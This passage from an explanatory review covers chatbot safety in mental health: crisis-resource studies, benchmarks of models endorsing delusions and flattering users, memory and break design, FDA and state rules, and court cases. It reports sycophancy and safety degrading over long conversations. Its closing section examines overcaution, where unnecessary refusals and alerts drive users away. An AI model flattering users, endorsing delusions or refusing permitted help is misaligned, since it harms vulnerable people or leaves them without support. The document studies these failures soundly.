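Researchers don't usually write tests for failures like these three. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact somebody but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash also gave no number, but the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away. A test that checks for a helpline number would mark all three as failures, while a clinician might think the last two went fairly well. The classifier also missed messages from another user, who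 had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

Dangerous conversations were also much rarer than in the simulations. When clinicians read 600 randomly selected conversations, only six (1%) mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves once a conversation turns dangerous, but they can't measure how often that happens.

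Ash gave crisis resources in all six conversations that called for them, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that it fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But that calculation includes the other 594 conversations, which didn't call for crisis resources. For people at risk, six successes out of six leave a failure rate of up to 39% plausible, by the same 95% standard as in the Limbic trial. The 77 out of 80 is better evidence, though it leaves out any case that the flagging software overlooked.

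We can't use this study to judge general-purpose assistants because the conversations came from people who had agreed to share their data and were using a product with two layers of protection. The researchers also didn't look for delusions or compare short conversations with long ones, so we can't tell from this study whether risk grows with conversation length in real use.

### Differences between model generations

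Newer models are generally safer, but progress hasn't been steady. In DelusionEval, delusional content appeared in 32.3% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% of those from its successor GPT-4o, and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 showed attachment to the user in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model.

In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, newer models scored better than older ones from the same company, except that Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02, where 1 means no concern. Claude models had played both user and judge, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still below any other model's score in the original test.

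Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional man developing psychosis. The table shows when each model first described his experiences as a possible mental health problem, and on how many days it advised him to step back from the chatbot.

| | First clinical description | Days advising a break |
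|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

One version of Claude Sonnet never reacted to the man's problem, while the next reacted on day 6. But Sterna and colleagues consider Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 premature, since the man had so far reported only mild oddities. GPT-5.1 Instant didn't describe the problem consistently until day 21, and even then it kept offering to help him itself.

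Models with the same name can behave differently depending on how they are accessed and when they are tested. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through ChatGPT and half through the API. The API is a direct connection for programmers, and most of the tests above used it. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many bad behaviours as good ones in August 2025, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. In ChatGPT, the two models suggested help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user needed it more.

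### What carries over from studies of older chatbots

Most of the studies that measured outcomes in people used GPT-4o or an older model. How often a chatbot flatters or endorses a delusion changes with each release, so a rate measured on GPT-4o is weak evidence about GPT-5.4. The same limit applies to results for the newest models in these tests, which also have successors.

Findings about how a given reply affects its reader should carry over better to newer models. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable reply made people surer they were right in a quarrel, and the same words from a newer model would probably have the same effect. A newer model might also write more effective replies, since GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-4o in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

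Reassuring results from older chatbots warrant the same caution. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at once, so it lost the beginning of any long conversation. Some newer models can process hundreds of times as much. A trial of an early chatbot therefore could not have detected harm that depends on the model drawing on hundreds of earlier messages.

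### From a bad reply to a harmed person

All of these tests score text, so a reply can count against a model without harming anyone. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and DelusionEval recorded this as positive affirmation, one of its five kinds of sycophancy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a reanalysis of DelusionEval's data, concludes that one such detection is not enough evidence of psychological harm. It also finds that a reply showing one of the behaviours DelusionEval tracks is more likely to show others, and that the next reply is more likely to repeat it. A run of flagged replies is therefore a better warning sign than a single one.

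The automated judges are only moderately accurate. DelusionEval's judge agreed with human readers about as often as the judge that scored the original chat logs. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings, which correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores. Ratings of the same exchange by two clinicians correlated at 0.41. The software agrees with a clinician about as well as another clinician does, but clinicians often disagree about which replies are worrying.

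Some judges also have too little context. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, simulated 2,160 scenarios based on 18 real cases, and an automated judge rated 37% of the replies as making matters worse. The judge was given each reply without the preceding conversation, so it could identify bad advice but could not tell when a reply was the fifth reassurance in a row.

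Simulated patients are a bigger problem, because they don't react as people do. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while reporting that it was in an ambulance and later in hospital. A real person might have closed the app much earlier, or trusted the chatbot more than any simulation would. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) and rated them more authentic than those of earlier methods, but a simulation can talk like a patient without changing its beliefs as a patient would. DelusionEval avoids invented patients, but its users never saw the new replies, so those replies could not steady them or make them worse.

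These tests are good evidence that some chatbots give worse replies as conversations lengthen and that newer models can avoid much of this. They don't measure how often people are harmed. On the DelusionEval histories, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions about a thirtieth as often as GPT-4o, but that doesn't mean it would harm a thirtieth as many people. One reply that agrees may be enough to harm someone who already believes the delusion, while another person might ignore 50.

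## What the evidence implies for the design of assistants

A developer can change most parts of an assistant's interactivity separately. The evidence best supports making the assistant agree less. The evidence for using reviewed crisis text is less direct, the case for limiting memory is weak, and reminders to take a break are almost untested.

### Agreeing less

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side made people less willing to repair a quarrel, whether the replies sounded warm or machine-like. A developer worried about users' judgement should therefore make the assistant less inclined to agree with users before making it less friendly.

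Assistants would do better to aim for an assessment that doesn't depend on who is asking than for constant disagreement, which did worse than impartiality in the Bayesian model. A developer could test an assistant by writing up the same quarrel between two sisters twice, once from each sister's point of view, and checking whether it tells both of them that they are right.

Training can make a model less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. The model also improved on other subjects.

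Users can find pushback tiresome. In December 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its models took over older conversations where Claude may have been flattering the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. The low rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected for bad replies, so some conversations may have needed no correction. But the difference between the models suggests that making a model more pleasant can also make it less likely to correct itself.

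### Fewer claims of feeling

An assistant can be friendly without claiming to be conscious or to love the user. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more attached but no healthier, so most users would probably lose little if assistants stopped seeking relationships with them. Making assistants very cold is risky too, since people were most likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version.

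The evidence for removing claims of sentience from assistants' replies is only moderate. These claims were correlated with longer conversations in the 19 people's chat logs, but no trial has tested the effect of removing them alone.

In OpenAI's example of the tone it wants, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. Someone who is housebound and has no friends nearby might still find this reply hurtful. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced the number of replies that fell short of its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%.

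### Limits on stored memory

The evidence doesn't justify switching off memory for everyone. Neither memory nor personal information made people measurably worse off in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. The remaining worry is about people with a developing delusion, whom those trials did not study.

A narrower limit would address that worry. An assistant could store facts and preferences, such as a user's job or a nut allergy, but not the user's interpretations of other people. If it has to record that a user suspects her colleagues of plotting against her, it would be safer to note what she said and when than to record her suspicion as fact.

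Any limit on an assistant's memory means that users have to explain themselves again. An assistant with no memory also can't recognize a frightened user's question as one it answered yesterday.

### Breaks and fresh starts

Starting a new conversation removes both the flattery that has built up and the evidence that someone is getting worse. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o became more dangerous as the fictional user Lee's conversation history grew, while GPT-5.2 became safer. A fresh start would therefore have made GPT-4o safer but GPT-5.2 less safe. Carrying a short note about warning signs into the new conversation might keep most of the benefits of both a fresh start and a long history.

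Companies already limit or interrupt long sessions. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, recalls that Microsoft temporarily capped sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 because long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI's announcements don't report whether people take them or feel better if they do.

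A break can also come while a user is in crisis. Morrin points out that premature endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, and that people who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation, so a sudden disconnection may interrupt their recovery. Morrin acknowledges that this doesn't prove any chatbot rule does harm, but it is a good reason not to let a timer cut off somebody who has just mentioned suicide.

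### Reviewed text for crises and high-risk topics

One wrong sentence can be fatal on a few subjects, such as drug doses, stopping psychiatric medication and weight targets for someone with an eating disorder. Clinicians can write the text on these subjects in advance, and software can show it when one of them comes up.

A separate program is probably more reliable than another instruction to the model for protecting users from harmful replies, but the evidence is indirect. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a filter caught harmful replies, while an instruction to put safety first did not make them less common. The Limbic trial did not test the app without its approved library and safety software, so it cannot show how much they contributed to the results.

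Anthropic uses a small model on Claude's website to scan each conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and trigger a banner with helplines. The numbers come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified list covering more than 170 countries, so users don't have to rely on a language model to generate the correct phone number.

Fixed text can still go wrong, as the scripted version of Tessa did, and people rarely call a helpline when its number appears without regard to their situation. The assistant should take the number from a reviewed list but also respond to what the user has said.

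### Three arrangements and one frightened user

A developer can combine text and conversation in different ways.

| | Generated conversation throughout | Reviewed text with a conversational guide | Static text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | The model writes it during the conversation | Clinicians write it, and the model helps the user find and apply it | An author writes it in advance |
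| Fit to the user | Close | Fairly close | Depends on the reader |
| Reinforcing a private false belief | Easy | Harder, but the guide's own remarks can still do it | Very hard |
| Response to a crisis | Immediate, but may be wrong | Immediate, with reviewed wording | None |
| Closest example in a trial | ChatGPT, in Kuta's trial | Limbic Care | Limbic's workbook |

The trials give no reason to expect any of these options to bring faster relief, so a developer has to choose mainly based on safety and whether people will keep using the product.

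Suppose a woman has headaches and fears a brain tumour. Her doctor has examined her and found nothing worrying, but she asks the assistant about it again every night.

Suppose a woman worried about headaches turns each night to an assistant that generates all its replies. On the first night, it explains that most headaches are harmless and lists the symptoms that would need a doctor. She feels better and goes to sleep. The next night she asks about pain on the left side, and by the fifth night she is asking about a twinge behind one eye. If she opens a new chat each time, every answer may be excellent, but after a month she has not got through a single evening without one. If the assistant remembered the earlier nights, it could point out the pattern and offer to help her wait before asking again. But it could also use its memory to tailor its reassurance more closely to her fear.

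With reviewed text and a guide, she gets much the same medical information on the first night, from a page a clinician has checked. On the second night, the guide asks whether anything has changed since she saw her doctor. If she describes a symptom on the warning list, it shows the reviewed advice on getting care. If nothing has changed, it reminds her that she already has a medical answer instead of composing another, and opens an exercise on health anxiety, such as putting off the question for ten minutes and writing down what happens to the fear. The guide helps her choose a delay she can manage and lengthen it over the following weeks.

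That arrangement has two weak points. The guide might mistake a new illness for the old fear, which would be far worse than reassuring her once too often, so the warning list has to take priority every night. She can also get her answer from another chatbot in seconds. To keep her from leaving, the guide has to express sympathy for how hard the evening is while declining to answer.

A workbook would explain why the relief never lasts and set the same exercise. It can't produce a thirtieth new answer, which may be good for her, but it also can't detect that she reads the page on tumours every night and skips the exercise. She might also soon stop using it, judging by how little people used Limbic's workbook.

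In theory, reviewed text with a guide suits her best. No trial has compared the three arrangements in people who seek reassurance.

### Monitoring across sessions

A test that scored one reply at a time would find nothing wrong with the woman's 30 answers. Morrin argues that this is a general problem, because risk often builds over the course of a conversation. Someone may lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people even though no single reply looks unsafe.

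Morrin therefore proposes evaluating whole dialogues. Researchers would record when the first warning sign appears, how the user's certainty changes, and whether the chatbot keeps challenging a belief or does so less over time. For the woman with headaches, a monitor could count the nights she asks and measure how soon she asks again after an answer.

Transcripts alone aren't enough, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin would also ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they feel the urge to continue, then track their sleep and behaviour. With consent, researchers could link donated transcripts to health records.

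ChatGPT has a narrower kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, the summaries increased safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many replies were still unsafe.

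The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist's question about poison as a threat. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so asking about a tumour every night wouldn't produce one.

The other drawback is reduced privacy. A record that somebody was suicidal in March is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data, and people who know that an assistant keeps such records may tell it less. Developers can reduce this problem by deleting notes quickly and letting users read them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how long ChatGPT keeps its notes or whether users can see them.

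False alarms limit what a company can do when its software flags a user as being in danger. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are in danger in a given week, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 113 of the 10,000, and only about one in eight of those would be in danger. With 800 million users, it would flag about 9 million a week.

Many false alarms are tolerable if they lead only to a gentler reply or a helpline banner, but not if they lead to a message to a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that sends such messages. An adult user names someone they trust, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review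 the case before any message goes out, and aim to finish within an hour. The message gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. Human review should reduce such mistakes, but it also means that a stranger reads a private conversation.

### What developers have measured

Companies' own tests support looking beyond single replies. The table shows figures Anthropic reported in December 2025 for the share of appropriate responses to messages about suicide and self-harm.

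| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on the single-message test, but the other two tests show that the older model was much worse. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude normally receives, so the finished product may behave differently.

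OpenAI compared its October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August version on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of replies that met its rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. However, OpenAI used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to score it. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

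OpenAI has also begun sending ChatGPT conversations that show acute distress to models it considers better suited to them. Before releasing a model, it now tests how the model responds to signs of delusions, mania and emotional reliance in users.

Outside checks are rarer. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers, with memory both on and off. Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, call developers' efforts uneven and only partly transparent. They recommend independent monitoring after release and public disclosure of harms, as with medicines. That would fill an important gap, because the companies' figures cover the assistants' replies,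 not what happened to the people who read them.

### What the FDA has considered

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and the agency has not reviewed most wellness apps on sale. A general-purpose assistant can therefore usually avoid FDA review if its maker doesn't present it as a treatment, even if millions of people use it as one.

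On 6 November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore left out the kind of product involved in most of the severe cases.

The advisers' suggestions would still suit a general-purpose assistant. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists a single-tap button to reach help, limits on screen time, warnings about overuse and a clear statement that the user isn't talking to a human therapist. The committee also thought waiting lists may not be ideal comparison groups in trials. It was more comfortable with a device that treats mild symptoms than one for moderate or severe depression. RAPS, a society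 for regulatory professionals, reports that the committee hesitated to recommend such a device for higher-risk patients, including children, without a clinician's oversight.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering devices of all kinds (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Katten, the paper's approach would base the requirements for a device on its clinical significance and how independently it acts. The paper also raises the idea of assessing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on doctors' training, and of monitoring the underlying language model after release. It states that it is not guidance and does not change policy.

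The FDA stopped accepting comments on 19 October. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy. On an app maker's page, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices as of the end of September. None was a generative product for a mental health condition.

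### What the states require

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but five states use broader wording that could include general-purpose assistants.

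All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing people to help. The evidence favours the second requirement over the first. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery influenced people just as much when they believed an AI had written it. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does when somebody remains suicidal after receiving a helpline number.

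At least eight other state laws deal only with therapy chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, these laws restrict companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional or as able to provide licensed care. Such rules may stop some people from trusting a chatbot too much, but they don't change how it responds to a delusion.

Two states have since added stricter rules for minors. California's law sets time limits, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. New York's law, signed in October, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans 12 kinds of unsafe features for minors, including pretending to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

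These laws focus on children and crises, while the best-known medical case reports of delusions concern adults. None of the main principles that Tobey and colleagues find in the 12 laws directly addresses excessive agreement, the feature with the best experimental evidence of harm.

### Why courts have treated books and chatbots differently

US courts have generally protected publishers from claims over bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges worried that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product.

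In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a companion chatbot app to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after using the chatbot heavily. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Unlike a book's publisher, a chatbot's maker decides how the product checks ages, when it interrupts a conversation and what it does when a user mentions suicide, and a family can argue that such a decision was a defect.

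That was one trial judge's ruling on whether a case could continue. Hopkins and colleagues cite a news report that the companies later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design contributed to the death. OpenAI reports that several mental health cases involving ChatGPT have been brought together in a single California proceeding, which may test the question further.

### The cost of restricting too much

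Restrictions can drive people to a less careful chatbot or a hostile forum, or leave them with no help. The psychiatrist Allen Frances thinks chatbots are useful for most people with everyday problems or milder disorders but dangerous for a minority with severe ones. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) notes that chatbots are often free, answer at any hour and let people admit things they would be ashamed to tell a therapist. An assistant that responded to every mention of sadness with a helpline number would deny most users these benefits to protect that minority.

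Businesses make a similar argument about regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but such a delay would still be a drawback for patients.

Restrictions on an assistant could do more harm than good if they drive users away. Suppose they prevent 5 serious harms per 10,000 users, and each user who leaves because of them runs an extra 1 in 100 risk of serious harm. The restrictions would then cause net harm if more than 5% of users left. Nobody knows either rate for a real assistant. Frances acknowledges relying mostly on intuition and experience, and gives no data on where people go when a chatbot turns them away.

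The objection is strongest against refusals and compulsory alerts. A teenager in California who dreads their parents' reaction may stop mentioning self-harm, or find a chatbot that ignores the law. The objection is much weaker against measures that let the conversation continue. An assistant can still answer the user without claiming to be conscious or taking sides against a sister whose account it hasn't heard. Caution about suicide doesn't require many refusals either. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests on the subject and responded appropriately to nearly 99% of requests that showed clear risk.

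Developers can also directly measure the harm done by unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to count them as failures, alongside harmful replies. Morrin suggests studying how such refusals affect people through supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending a risky conversation. Researchers could contact participants a week later and ask whether they had talked to a friend, a doctor, another chatbot or nobody.
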